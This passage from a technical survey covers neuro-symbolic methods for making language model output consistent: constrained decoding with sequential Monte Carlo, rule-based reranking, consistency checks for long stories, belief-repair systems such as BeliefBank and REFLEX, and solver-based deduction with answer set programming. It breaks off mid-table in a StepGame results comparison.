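Code suits this approach because it is already formal and needs no translation. Stories suit it much less, because the translation step of the 2021 system needs a complete sentence, and whether a fragment such as "Mary dropped the" breaks a rule depends on the next noun. Checking is also slow. Loula, LeBrun and colleagues (2025) point out in *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo* that the program has to test every possible next token, and a vocabulary has tens of thousands. Fast algorithms exist for grammars, but not for checks that run a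 program or simulate a robot.

Masking has the same bias as the 2021 loop because it fixes each token without accounting for what will follow. In *Sequential Monte Carlo Steering of Large Language Models using Probabilistic Programs*, Lew, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2023) asked a model to continue "The Fed says" without using any word longer than five letters. With masking, one continuation reached "a 30-yr fixed mortg" and could go no further. Masking allowed "mortg" because it has only five letters, but completing the word as "mortgage" would break the rule.

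*The Parser Already Knows* (2026) gives a small example. A grammar accepts strings of five binary digits, except that a string starting with 0 must continue with zeros. This leaves 17 valid strings, 00000 and the sixteen that start with 1. A model that gives all strings equal probability should produce each valid one with probability 1/17. With masking, both first digits are valid and equally likely, but only zeros can follow a 0, so 00000 appears half the time and each of the other sixteen strings has probability 1/32.

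### Several drafts at once

Sequential Monte Carlo, an older statistical method that Lew and colleagues applied to language models, works on several drafts at once. In its simplest form, the program extends ten drafts by one sentence each, deletes those that fail the check, and copies the survivors until there are ten again. If five drafts begin in the market and five in the cellar, an average of 4.5 market drafts and 0.5 cellar drafts survive. After copying, about nine in ten drafts take place in the market, which is the correct proportion.

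The method wastes less work if it also uses masking. No draft then fails outright, so the program has to penalize difficult contexts in another way. It gives each draft a weight and repeats three steps:

1. It extends every draft by one token, drawn from the allowed ones.
2. It multiplies the draft's weight by the total probability that the language model gave to allowed tokens before the mask removed the others.
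3. It draws a new set of drafts in proportion to the weights, so that promising drafts multiply and poor ones disappear.

The draft ending in "mortg" loses nearly all its weight at the next token because the model gave almost all its probability to "age", which is forbidden. Lew and colleagues call this a form of hindsight. Their system used it to continue the sentence with "it will buy $100B in debt per month".

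Loula and colleagues added checks that are too slow to run on every possible token. Let Φ(x) be the score that such a check gives to a partial text x, which can be 0 or 1 for a hard constraint or anything in between for a soft one. The weight of a draft after t tokens is then

$$w_t = w_{t-1}\cdot L(x_{<t})\cdot\frac{\Phi(x_{\le t})}{\Phi(x_{<t})}$$

where L is the total probability of the allowed tokens. The slow check now runs once per draft instead of once per vocabulary entry, and it can wait for a natural unit such as a complete line of code.

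The researchers tried this on four tasks with Llama 3 models and ten drafts. The models had to state the goal of a block-stacking problem formally, propose drug-like molecules, and write data-science code and database queries. Scores run from 0 to 1 and measure drug-likeness for the molecules and accuracy for the other tasks.

| Task | Model alone | With a grammar mask | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|
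| Block-stacking goals | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.42 |
| Molecules | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.58 |
| Data-science code | 0.21 | not used | 0.41 |
| Database queries | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.62 |

Most of the improvement on the first three tasks comes from the slow checks. For the block-stacking goals, a simulator carried out the given plan and tested whether it reached the goal the model had written. For the data-science code, the check ran each unfinished program on the task's test case and looked for crashes. The programs were later graded on the same test cases, so this check used information that such checks usually lack.

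Correcting the bias of masking had a smaller effect. Without the slow checks, the correction raised the score from 0.19 to 0.23 for molecules and from 0.56 to 0.60 for queries, but did not significantly change the score for block-stacking goals. Loula and colleagues suggest that the bias may be less severe in code than in ordinary prose, where a model has many more ways to begin text that it can't finish well under the rules.

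Running ten drafts takes more computation than running one, but in three of the four tasks the method matched or beat one that uses ten times as many drafts and checks them only once they are finished. In three tasks it also let a small model outperform one more than eight times its size.

### What tight constraints cost

Grammar-aligned decoding, a method from 2024, tries to remove the bias without parallel drafts. As *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) explains, it relies on a quantity called expected future grammaticality, the probability c(x) that the model, left to continue freely from the partial text x, would end with a valid output. The correct probability for the next token w is

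$$P(w\mid x,\ \text{valid})=P(w\mid x)\cdot\frac{c(xw)}{c(x)}$$

In the story example, c is 0.9 for the market, 0.1 for the cellar and 0.5 before the opening, so the market gets 0.5 × 0.9/0.5 = 0.9. Computing c exactly is usually impossible. The 2024 method starts with an overestimate and lowers it whenever a sample reveals an invalid path, so its output improves over repeated samples.

The improvement can be slow. *AdapTrack* (2025) compared the method with plain masking on four datasets and found a large advantage only on the binary strings. On two of the other datasets, the methods performed about the same. AdapTrack's own correction came closer to the model's true proportions on all four. The bias also affects speculative decoding, a fast technique used commercially, in which a small model drafts several tokens and a larger one accepts or rejects them. *Future Validity is the Missing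 Statistic* proves that adding a grammar to this procedure produces the same proportions as masking.

Another remedy is to train the model until it follows the grammar on its own. *GrammarRL* (2026) reports an average gain of 9.8 points over masking that always takes the most probable allowed token. On two of three tasks, the trained model matched or beat sequential Monte Carlo, which generated ten times as much text.

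Reweighting cannot fix the harm done by a grammar that permits only the final formula, because the model then has to answer without a chain of thought. CRANE, another method from 2025, therefore lets the model reason in free text and enforces the grammar only on the formal parts of its output. This is also a reason for a story checker to constrain a story's facts but not its wording, as the 2021 system did.

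### Rules that add a score

All these methods can treat a rule as a veto, which is risky when the rule itself might be wrong. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Synergy for World Modeling*, let rules adjust the generator's preferences instead. Their system, NESYS, predicts what happens next in a text-based environment after an agent acts. A language model assigns a probability pᵢ to each candidate outcome i. Each rule j is a Python function that returns a score eᵢⱼ, normally between −1 and 1, and zero if the rule doesn't apply. The system adds up the scores with learned weights wⱼ and picks the candidate with the highest adjusted value:

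$$\tilde p_i = p_i\,\exp\Big(\gamma\sum_j w_j e_{ij}\Big),\qquad \gamma = 1+\max_k\log p_k-\min_k\log p_k$$

This is log-linear reranking, because the rules add to the model's score on a logarithmic scale. Suppose Mary, in the office, reaches for an apple that is in the bedroom. The model gives 80% to "Mary takes the apple" and 20% to "There is no apple here". Then γ is about 2.4. A rule of weight 1 that scores the first candidate at −1 lowers its value from 0.8 to 0.07, which is below 0.2, so the correct candidate wins. With γ fixed at 1, the value would fall only to 0.29, and the wrong candidate would still win.

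The formula for γ makes the penalty almost as strong as a hard cutoff. Since γ is always larger than the widest gap between the model's log-probabilities, a one-point difference in the rule score outweighs any difference in log-probability. Consistent with this, replacing the added score with an actual hard cutoff changed average accuracy only from 82.7% to 82.3% with one language model and from 83.7% to 83.6% with another. Fixing γ at 1 lowered the averages to 70.1% and 73.9%.

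GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, looked at groups of similar mistakes and wrote each rule as a function to correct one group. The system kept a function only if it raised accuracy on a development set. The researchers then trained the language model mainly on examples that the rules did not cover. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions in a science game (ScienceWorld), a simulated shop (WebShop) and a crafting game (PlanCraft).

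| Environment | Language model | Model trained on all data | Model trained on selected data | Rules alone | Selected data plus rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceWorld | Llama, 1B | 64.4 | 61.7 | 54.7 | 68.3 |
| ScienceWorld | Qwen, 4B | 68.3 | 68.5 | 58.4 | 71.0 |
| WebShop | Llama, 1B | 47.5 | 45.9 | 91.5 | 92.2 |
| WebShop | Qwen, 4B | 47.3 | 46.1 | 90.8 | 92.6 |
| PlanCraft | Llama, 1B | 80.5 | 75.4 | 81.2 | 87.7 |
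| PlanCraft | Qwen, 4B | 90.1 | 85.1 | 77.0 | 88.4 |

The combination beats training on all the data in five of the six cases, using 35% to 60% of the examples. In the shop, though, the language model adds less than two points to what the rules score alone. The two parts complement each other better in the science game, where, with the smaller model, neither alone comes close to the combined score.

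These were multiple-choice tests, so the right answer was always among the candidates. The 2021 grid-world checker did not have this advantage, and it failed because its network never proposed a walk to the southwest. In a more open test, NESYS advised a shopping agent that had no predefined outcomes to choose from. The agent's average reward over 100 sessions rose from 0.28 to 0.33, and the same advice without the rules did not help.

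Applying the rules outside the model also worked better than putting them in the prompt, as an earlier system, WALL-E, does. In the science game, WALL-E's approach raised the untrained Llama model's accuracy from 32.3% to 38.3%, while adding rule scores raised it to 48.8%. Zhao and colleagues attribute the difference to small models often failing to follow instructions.

### Planning a story with a solver

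Rules can also be applied before any prose is written. In answer set programming, a person writes down conditions and a solver finds combinations of facts that satisfy all of them. Wang and Kreminski (2024) used it to generate story outlines, each a sequence of abstract scene types that the rules allow, and had a language model write the scenes. They mainly wanted variety, since language models tend to tell similar stories, and the guided stories differed more from one another than the unguided ones.

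Even when an outline is valid, the prose may not follow it. An outline is also too coarse to prevent most contradictions, as Wan and Chen (2026) observe in *Scaling Long-Form Story Generation via Narrative State Tracking*. Because it is written in advance, it cannot include the details that a writer invents in chapter three and must not contradict in chapter thirty.

### Counting contradictions in long stories

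In *Finding Flawed Fictions* (2025), Ahuja, Sclar and Tsvetkov found that the language models of the time struggled to detect plot holes, especially in longer stories.

*Lost in Stories* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) introduced ConStory-Bench, the benchmark that most later work uses. It has 2,000 prompts for stories of 8,000 to 10,000 words. A language model, o4-mini, searches the stories for 19 kinds of error and quotes both conflicting passages. GPT-5 had the lowest error rate, 0.11 per 10,000 words, compared with 0.31 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.52 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Contradictions tended to appear around the middle of a story and involve facts from its first third.

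The judge found only 55% of 1,000 errors planted in 200 stories. Two professional web novelists found 17%, so human readers are no better as a reference. If natural errors are about as hard to spot as planted ones, the true error rates are nearly twice the reported ones.

Changing the judge can matter even more. Wan and Chen used a newer judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with revised instructions, and measured 6.2 kinds of error per 10,000 words in stories of about 9,400 words that DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote in one go. A study that kept o4-mini as the judge measured 1.3 for the same writing model and type of prompt, although from only five stories. Scores from different papers are therefore not comparable, and only comparisons under one judge are very useful for evaluating a method.

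The newer judge detected all 120 explicit contradictions that Wan and Chen planted, including pairs about 100,000 words apart, but it also reported the targeted type of error for a quarter of the planted pairs that did not conflict. A weaker judge had found only 53% of the contradictions in the longest stories, so earlier claims that long stories are as consistent as short ones may partly reflect contradictions that the judges missed.

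### Records and checks for long stories

Wan and Chen tested whether a written record helps a model keep a novel consistent. Their system, NSTAgent, writes one chapter at a time. After each chapter, the language model updates a structured record with three parts: each character's current state, past events that may matter later, and plot threads still to be resolved, such as an unexplained clue. The model can also search and reread earlier chapters. The comparison system instead rewrites a free-text summary after each chapter. The table gives the contradictions per 10,000 words that the judge reported, first with the summary and then with NSTAgent.

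| Story length in words | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 9.2 → 6.4 | 6.7 → 6.8 |
| 20,000 | 10.9 → 8.4 | 9.0 → 7.7 |
| 50,000 | 11.5 → 8.9 | 9.1 → 7.7 |
| 100,000 | 11.8 → 7.2 | 9.4 → 7.2 |

The stronger model, GPT-5.6 Luna, gains nothing from the record at 10,000 words, but at 100,000 words the record reduces its contradictions by 23% and those of DeepSeek-V4-Flash by 39%. The benefit is greatest for exact details that a summary tends to blur. In DeepSeek's longest stories, mismatches in a character's appearance fall by half and confusions of names by three quarters. Removing either the record or the search tools makes the stories less consistent, so some of the gain comes from rereading.

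Adding structure does not always make stories more consistent. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, DOME, an earlier system that stores a story as a graph of entities and relations, produced 16.8 contradictions per 10,000 words, compared with 9.3 when the model wrote the whole story in one go. DOME also needed about 3,500 model calls per story.

NSTAgent has the record of the 2021 system without its rules. The language model decides what to write down, and no separate program tests a new chapter against the record. ConWriter comes closer to a dual-system design. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ConWriter*, describe how it writes scene by scene and derives three lists of conditions for each scene. If Mary is to give Daniel a key, the lists could be:

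- **Before the scene:** Mary has the key.
- **After the scene:** Daniel has the key.
- **Forbidden:** Mary still has the key afterwards.

The system counts the conditions the draft violates, plus broader errors such as those in timeline and style. It accepts the scene only if the count is zero. Otherwise it rewrites the offending sentences and checks again, up to a limit. Unlike the 2021 loop, it passes details of the errors to the generator and keeps the rest of the scene. It checks most closely the passages where the language model was uncertain. This is consistent with a ConStory-Bench finding that next-token uncertainty was 12% to 19% higher in contradictory passages than in the text as a whole.

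ConWriter reduced the density of detected errors by 51% to 87% in eight of nine combinations of three recent models and three story lengths, with o4-mini as the judge. In the ninth, GPT-5.4-nano made no detectable errors without ConWriter. Removing the structured checks raised the error density for DeepSeek-V4-Flash's shortest stories from 0.13 to 0.68 per 10,000 words, so the checks seem to contribute much of the gain.

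Those percentages are based on very few errors, because each combination covers only 20 stories. Based on the densities and lengths for DeepSeek's shortest stories, the judge found about ten errors in the unchecked versions and one in ConWriter's. People wrote the kinship rules of 2021 and could inspect them in advance, whereas ConWriter derives new conditions for every scene. A scene can satisfy a badly chosen condition and still contradict the story.

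## From 2021: keeping a model's stated beliefs consistent

The 2021 story checker never revises a sentence it has accepted. This works for fiction, where Daniel has the apple because the story says so. But when a language model answers questions about the real world, the earlier answer may be the wrong one. In *BeliefBank*, Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues (2021) quote a real exchange in which a model answered that oxygen is colorless, then that it is blue, then that plants produce oxygen, and then that the gas plants produce is green. Rejecting new answers that conflict with earlier ones would have kept "colorless", but only because that question happened to come first.

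BeliefBank stores every answer from the model and lets a solver revise any of them, old or new. A "belief" here is just a statement that the model labels true when queried.

### Finding the cheapest repair

The system asks a fixed question-answering model, Macaw, yes-or-no questions about animals and plants. It works in four steps:

1. It stores each answer with the model's confidence in it, a number between 0 and 1.
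2. It adds hand-collected rules, such as "if X is a dog, X has a tail", each with a penalty for breaking it.
3. After each batch of questions, the solver looks for the set of true and false labels with the lowest total penalty, and the system updates its record.
4. Before asking a new question, the system puts three stored beliefs about the same animal or plant into the prompt. Macaw wrongly answered that a swallow has gills, but answered correctly after a reminder that a swallow is not a fish.

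Step 3 is a weighted MaxSAT problem. Instead of only returning "sat" or "unsat", the solver takes a price for each formula and minimizes the total price of those that come out false. If the model gave answer aᵢ with confidence wᵢ, and breaking rule j costs vⱼ, the solver chooses labels zᵢ that minimize

$$\lambda\sum_i w_i\,[z_i\neq a_i]\;+\;\sum_j v_j\,[\text{rule } j \text{ is broken}]$$

where each bracket equals 1 if its condition holds and 0 otherwise. The number λ sets how much the model's answers count against the rules.

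Suppose the model answers yes to "a swallow is a bird" with confidence 0.9 and to "a swallow is a fish" with confidence 0.55. The penalty for breaking the rule that nothing is both a bird and a fish is 1, and λ is 1. The last column swaps the two confidences.

| Bird | Fish | What the labels violate | Cost | Cost after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | the rule | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| true | false | the fish answer | **0.55** | 0.90 |
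| false | true | the bird answer | 0.90 | **0.55** |
| false | false | both answers | 1.45 | 1.45 |

With the original confidences, the repair with the lowest penalty drops the belief that a swallow is a fish. With the confidences swapped, the solver keeps that belief and discards the true one. Both results are consistent. If the penalty for breaking the rule were only 0.5, the solver would leave the contradiction in place.

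Other beliefs can lead the solver to keep the true answer. Suppose that, after the swap, the record also contains "a swallow has feathers" with confidence 0.8, and a rule that anything with feathers is a bird, with a penalty of 0.7 for breaking it. Dropping the belief that a swallow is a bird now breaks this rule too, for a total penalty of 1.25, so the solver drops the belief that it is a fish, for a penalty of 0.90. Something similar happened in the experiments when Macaw answered that a pine is both a plant and a vertebrate. Rejecting "plant" would have conflicted with other answers, such as "a pine is a tree", so the solver rejected "vertebrate".

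### When a repair adds right answers

*Automated Consistency Analysis of LLMs* (2025) notes that if a model's repeated answers to one prompt are all accurate, they are also consistent, but they can be consistent and still wrong. A contradiction therefore proves that at least one answer or rule is wrong.

A repair may also make the answers more accurate, depending on the kind of conflict. Suppose a model answers yes to two statements that cannot both be true under a rule, and the solver rejects one.

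| The facts | Right answers before | Right answers after |
|---|---|---|
| One statement is true | 1 | 2 or 0 |
| Neither statement is true | 0 | 1 |
| Both are true and the rule is wrong | 2 | 1 |

If one statement is true and the solver rejects the false one with probability q, the expected number of right answers after the repair is 2q, which exceeds the original 1 only if q is above one half. A solver that flipped a coin would remove every such contradiction and leave accuracy unchanged on average. Repairs raise accuracy when the rules are right and the weights lead the solver to reject the false answer more than half the time. They also help a model that says yes too often, because even a coin flip will then often reject a false statement.

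### BeliefBank's results

The BeliefBank dataset has 2,612 rules. Most come from ConceptNet, a database of everyday knowledge, and the researchers filtered these by hand. The rest make neighboring categories, such as birds and fish, mutually exclusive. The test questions cover 12,525 statements about 85 animals and plants. Most statements are false, so Kassner and colleagues measured accuracy by F1, which combines the share of yes answers that are right with the share of true statements that get a yes. Consistency is the share of applicable rules that the record satisfies. The table gives both scores as percentages, measured after the last question.

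| System | F1 | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Macaw alone | 69.3 | 72.5 |
| With random beliefs about the same entity in the prompt | 77.8 | 72.3 |
| With the most relevant beliefs in the prompt | 79.5 | 81.0 |
| With the solver | 85.8 | 96.0 |
| With the solver and relevant beliefs | 86.6 | 97.0 |

In the second row, accuracy rises by 8.5 points and consistency doesn't change. Kassner and colleagues speculated that seeing its own earlier answers may help a model focus on important facts, or clarify which sense of "swallow" is meant in the question. Showing it beliefs about other animals and plants made no significant difference.

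The solver raised both measures, but the conditions were favorable. Macaw answered yes to about 98% of the true statements, but only about 54% of its yes answers were right. It even answered yes to "a poodle is a bathroom". With so many false yes answers, rejecting one side of a conflict was likely to correct an error.

Annotators labeled some statements in the answer key by hand, and the researchers used the rules to derive the other labels. Answers that obey the rules are therefore more likely to match the key, which may explain part of the 16.5-point gain.

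Some repairs introduced errors. Macaw correctly answered that a rat is not a cat, but it also answered that rats have tails and catch mice. Several weak rules linked such traits to cats, and together they outweighed the strong rule against a rat being a cat, so the solver recorded that a rat is a cat. Reminders can also spread errors. After the false reminder "a poodle is not a mammal", Macaw changed its correct answer that a poodle is a dog.

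In a small trial, a person corrected the model's wrong beliefs, about six on average, after the first tenth of the questions. Final F1 and consistency each rose by two points beyond the direct effect of the corrections.

### Rules from other models, and from the same one

BeliefBank requires rules written in advance. *Enhancing Self-Consistency and Performance of Pre-Trained Language Models through Natural Language Inference* (Mitchell, Noh and colleagues, 2022) removed this requirement with ConCoRD, a system that uses a neural inference model to estimate whether one answer entails or contradicts another. This is the same kind of model as the neural scorer that failed in 2021, but here its outputs only add penalties that the solver weighs against the answers.

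ConCoRD can also choose among several candidate answers. In one example, a model's top answer for the capital of both Afghanistan and Georgia is Tbilisi. The inference model detects the conflict, and the solver changes the answer for Afghanistan to Kabul, the original model's second choice.

Apart from a tunable weight that balances the two models, the penalty for rejecting an answer with probability p is log(p/(1−p)), and the penalty for breaking a relation with estimated probability r is −log(1−r). The penalty for rejecting a 90% answer is therefore about eleven times that for rejecting a 55% answer, compared with less than twice in the swallow example.

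On BeliefBank's questions, ConCoRD raised the F1 of a Macaw model from 83.1% to 91.4%. This gain is not comparable with BeliefBank's, which started from 69.3%. When Mitchell and colleagues gave the same solver the hand-collected rules instead, consistency rose from 92.0% to 93.4% but F1 fell to 86.2%, even though those rules had helped to produce the answer key. They suggest that detecting relations case by case and discarding doubtful ones may work better than applying fixed rules rigidly.

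Maieutic prompting, named after Socrates' method of questioning, also generates the statements that the solver weighs. In *Maieutic Prompting*, Jung, Welleck and colleagues (2022) noticed that GPT-3 accepted both "One is a number that comes before zero" and "One is a number that comes after zero", so they asked it to explain why a statement is true and also why it is false. They treated each explanation as a new statement to explain in the same way, which produced a tree. A branch stops once GPT-3 gives opposite answers to a statement and its negation, and the system prunes branches that never reach that point. A MaxSAT solver then labels each statement, including the original, as true or false in the way that best fits the whole tree.

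On Com2Sense, a test of common sense, this method reached 72.5% accuracy, compared with 61.4% for a majority vote over 20 separately explained answers. Much of the gain came from a small inference model, separate from GPT-3, that judged how the explanations relate to one another. When Jung and colleagues replaced its judgments with GPT-3's own probabilities, accuracy fell to 65.6%. That is still higher than the majority vote, so a model's own answers contain some information that voting misses.

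*Language Models with Rationality* (Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues, 2023) describes REFLEX as a rational layer on top of a language model. That one model supplies almost everything REFLEX uses. For each option in a multiple-choice question, the model generates supporting statements, then further statements that support those. It also rates its confidence in every statement and inference. The system adds the negation of each statement, with a rule that exactly one of the pair should be true. The resulting graph contains more than 350 statements per question on average.

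The graph can help correct a mistake even when the model is confident in it. For example, the model answers that both giraffes and spiders give live birth, and is more confident about spiders. The graph also contains the model's beliefs that a spider is not a rodent, that giraffes are mammals, and that mammals give live birth. Based on these, the solver rejects the claim that spiders give live birth.

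Such rescues were too rare to change overall accuracy much. On EntailmentBank, a set of science questions, REFLEX raised consistency from 87.0% to 96.1%, while accuracy went from 79.4% to 79.9%. On two other datasets, accuracy changed by +1.0 and −0.2 points. In a review of 50 wrong answers, about 30% involved a missing rule. For example, the system concluded that a person can't survive the loss of a lung, because the graph had no rule that one lung is enough. In roughly another 30%, the solver failed to correct a false belief, either because the model was too confident or because the graph held little evidence against it.

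The rules, beliefs and confidences all come from the same network, so a network with a misconception can also produce rules and beliefs that support it. The solver then has little basis for rejecting the misconception, and q stays near one half. Accuracy is also a narrow measure, because it counts only the chosen option, not the hundreds of statements behind it. REFLEX's clearer benefit is that a user can see which beliefs support an answer.

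### Reasoning with the contradictions left in

A solver that must choose between contradictory statements will sometimes choose the wrong one. The alternative is to keep both, which paraconsistent logics allow because a contradiction in them does not entail every other statement. In *Sound and Complete Neurosymbolic Reasoning with LLM-Grounded Interpretations*, Allen, Chhikara and colleagues (2026) extend a system they first published in 2025, which reasons in a paraconsistent logic and gets its facts from a language model.

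For each basic statement, the system asks the model whether it can verify the statement and, separately, whether it can refute it. The table gives the results for three large models from 2024 and 2025 on short factual claims, half of them true.

| Verified | Refuted | How the system treats the claim | Share of claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | no | true | 22.8% |
| no | yes | false | 35.7% |
| yes | yes | contradictory | 31.0% |
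| no | no | unknown | 10.6% |

The models both verified and refuted nearly a third of the claims, a conflict that a single true-or-false question would have hidden. The double question gave a definite verdict on only 58% of the claims, with an F1 score of 0.74 on those. A single question scored 0.66, but on all the claims, including the hard ones. Abstaining whenever the model's confidence is low might work equally well, but the experiment did not test that.

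Allen and colleagues also built a demonstration with 28 rules and 200 facts about medicines. They deliberately made some rules false, such as one stating that benzodiazepines are not addictive. The reasoner derived 712 further statements and checked each against GPT-4o, finding 92 contradictions, 25 of them about opioids that the rules classed as non-addictive. Sound conclusions, such as that ibuprofen relieves pain, remained usable. BeliefBank would have had to settle all 92 conflicts by weight, while this system flags them for a person to decide.

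The researchers prove that their reasoner stays sound and complete when a language model supplies the facts. The proof covers the inferences but not the accuracy of the facts. It requires each of the model's answers to stay fixed during reasoning, so the system permanently stores the first answer, even if it is wrong.

### How consistent current models are

Larger models contradict themselves less. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), which tests whether models lie, found that their stated beliefs pass consistency checks more often as models grow. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) found that larger and more capable models also come closer to the correct rule for revising probabilities given evidence. Models' probabilities are still rarely exactly coherent, but according to *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026), they usually need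 only modest adjustments to become so.

Language models still have trouble with logically reworded questions. Gu and Chen (2026), in *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models*, wrote 350 simple logic questions and reworded each in four ways, for example with a double negation. They ran the test in April 2026. The last column gives the share of questions that a model answered correctly in all five versions.

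| Model | Original wording right | All five versions right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 98.9% | 60.3% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, high reasoning effort | 96.0% | 85.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.9% | 86.6% |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning effort | 92.9% | 86.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 95.1% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.9% | 89.4% |
| o4-mini | 98.6% | 96.9% |

If every version were as easy as the original and errors were independent, GPT-5.4-mini would get all five right about 95% of the time. It scores lower mostly because of errors on double negations and on contrapositives, which turn "if it rains, the ground is wet" into "if the ground is not wet, it isn't raining".

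Gu and Chen call the last column consistency, but it also requires every answer to be correct. A model that wrongly answered "cannot be determined" to all five versions would be consistent and still fail. GPT-5.4 with high reasoning effort often gave that answer to questions about "all" and "some", where its score fell from 92% to 20%. In the other categories combined, its score rose from 85.7% to 97.7%.

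Asking the same question repeatedly is a weaker test. *Illusions of Confidence?* (2026) examined 995 questions that a model answered correctly every time. Accuracy on such questions can still fall sharply when the prompt contains misleading context, to 33.8% in the paper's lead example. Answers held up much better when the model was also right about neighboring facts, which supports BeliefBank's approach of checking related statements together. In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained models to give steadier probabilities when they answer one question many times. They report better coherence with no loss of accuracy, a more modest result than a gain in accuracy.

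*Quantifying Cross-Query Contradictions in Multi-Query LLM Reasoning* (Salla, Amancherla and Saravanan, 2026), a recent successor to BeliefBank, separates the two measures most clearly. Models receive short case files, such as a meeting schedule, with several related questions about each, and label each queried statement as entailed, contradicted or unknown. A solver checks whether the answers are consistent with each other and with the premises. If they aren't, it returns an unsatisfiable core, which the model uses to revise as few answers as possible. These are the results for DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model.

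| Method | Answers right | Case files with no contradiction | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answers | 80% | 56% | 1.00 |
| Majority vote over 20 attempts | 86% | 63% | 2.75 |
| Solver check, conflicts become "unknown" | 82% | 88% | 1.30 |
| Solver check and repair | 85% | 94% | 1.55 |

Voting gave slightly more right answers than repair but left contradictions in over a third of the case files. Repair removed most of these contradictions and took little more than half as long. As in 2021, the 94% was measured with the same kind of check that the system had used to correct its answers, and the model mistranslated about 7% of the answers in a manually checked sample. A system could also look consistent by answering "unknown" more often, since that commits it to nothing, but Salla and colleagues found that the share of "unknown" answers hardly changed.

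The case files contain all the premises, and the system already translates them into logic for the solver, so the solver could work out the answers without the model first making a mistake. Salla and colleagues used solvers this way to verify the benchmark's answer key.

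## From 2023: letting a solver do the deduction

From 2023, several research groups built systems in which the language model only translates a problem into formulas, and a solver works out what follows from them. The model produces no proposals to reject, as it did in the 2021 story writer, and no stated beliefs to repair.

The main argument for this division of labor is that even small errors in a chain of thought carry over into later steps and grow, as Yang, Shao and colleagues (2025) explain in *Neuro-Symbolic Artificial Intelligence*. The chance of a mistake therefore rises with the number of steps, just as the chance of a contradiction rises with the length of a story. A solver makes every step without error, but the model has to translate every relevant fact correctly, because the solver gives no warning when a wrong fact leads to a wrong answer.

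### Answer set programs instead of Python

In *Coupling Large Language Models with Logic Programming*, Yang, Ishay and Lee (2023) built directly on the 2021 model. They objected that its Python checker took a lot of work, suited only one task and was hard to reuse or combine with others. They kept GPT-3 as the translator, with a very similar prompt for bAbI, but wrote the rules in answer set programming.

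An answer set program consists of facts, rules and constraints. A rule has the form "head :- body" and makes the head true whenever the body is true. A constraint has no head and rules out any solution in which its body is true. The solver, here a program called Clingo, looks for an answer set, which is a set of facts that obeys all the rules and constraints and contains nothing the rules don't support. A program can have one answer set, several or none.

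Answer set programming differs from Z3 mainly in how it handles a statement that nobody has asserted or denied. Z3 leaves the statement open, whereas in an answer set program "not p" holds whenever the rules give no support for p. A programmer can therefore write one rule for every kind of fact, under which a fact that holds at time T still holds at T+1 unless some event ended it. If Daniel picks up the apple and the story mentions no event that ends his possession, he still has it a moment later. Adding the sentence "Daniel dropped the apple" removes that conclusion, whereas in classical logic a new premise never removes an old conclusion. Facts also persisted in the 2021 checker, but only because Python variables keep their values until a command changes them.

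Yang and colleagues grouped their rules into modules for events over time, the effects of actions, positions on a grid and family relations. They used the grid module in three of the four benchmarks they tested. Each task still needs its own translation prompt and usually a few extra rules.

The family module also corrects the in-law mistake in the 2021 kinship rules, which treated every grandparent of a person's child as that person's parent. The new rule has two alternatives in its head, "parent" and "parent-in-law", and the solver tries both. The module still fails on *Hamlet*, where Gertrude marries Claudius, her son's uncle, because it makes a child's uncle the sibling or sibling-in-law of the child's mother and forbids her to marry either.

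### A spatial puzzle

StepGame is a benchmark of short stories about the positions of objects, with a question about two of them. Here is a story in its style: "J is above K at 2 o'clock. L is at K's 9 o'clock. L is below M and to the left of it. What is the relation of J to M?" GPT-3 translates each sentence separately:

```
top_right("J", "K").
left("L", "K").
down_left("L", "M").
query("J", "M").
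```

The grid module assigns an offset to each direction, such as (−1, 0) for left and (1, 1) for top right. Its main rule, slightly simplified, computes one object's position from another's:

```
location(A, X+DX, Y+DY) :- location(B, X, Y), is(A, R, B), offset(R, DX, DY).
```

Capital letters outside quotation marks are variables here, so the rule applies to any two objects A and B in any relation R. The solver then reaches the answer in five steps:

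1. It places M, the second object in the question, at (0, 0).
2. L is below and left of M, so L is at (−1, −1).
3. L is left of K, so K is right of L, at (0, −1).
4. J is above and right of K, so J is at (1, 0).
5. J is therefore at the same height as M and further right, and the answer is "right".

The benchmark adds many distracting sentences, such as "N is above L", which would place N at (−1, 0) without affecting the answer.

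The answer depends on the unstated assumption that every relation in the story spans exactly one grid cell. In ordinary English, J could be far enough above K to be higher than M, so the right answer would be that the story doesn't give enough information to tell. The module works on StepGame because the benchmark is built on the same assumption.

### The scores, and the errors in the answer keys

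On bAbI, the solver removed nearly all of GPT-3's errors. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for some of the tasks and for all twenty combined.

| bAbI task | GPT-3 with a few examples | GPT-3 with chain of thought | GPT-3 with the solver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two supporting facts | 60.8 | 72.2 | 100 |
| Three supporting facts | 39.6 | 54.1 | 100 |
| Basic deduction | 57.0 | 95.0 | 100 |
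| Path finding | 21.0 | 28.7 | 100 |
| Average of all 20 tasks | 80.3 | 86.2 | 99.99 |

Only two answers differed from the answer key, and both questions were ambiguous. In one story Bill gives Mary a football and then an apple, and the question is what Bill gave to Mary. Neural networks had already reached 99.85% on bAbI after 10,000 training examples, so the advance was that the solver version needed only a handful of sample translations. The whole benchmark cost $41 in fees, compared with $280 for chain of thought.

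The solver's contribution is clearer on StepGame because the benchmark has questions of ten lengths. SynSup, in the fourth column, was the best neural network trained on the benchmark.

| Steps needed | GPT-3 with a few examples | GPT-3 with chain of thought | SynSup | GPT-3 with the solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55 | 61 | 98.6 | 92.6 |
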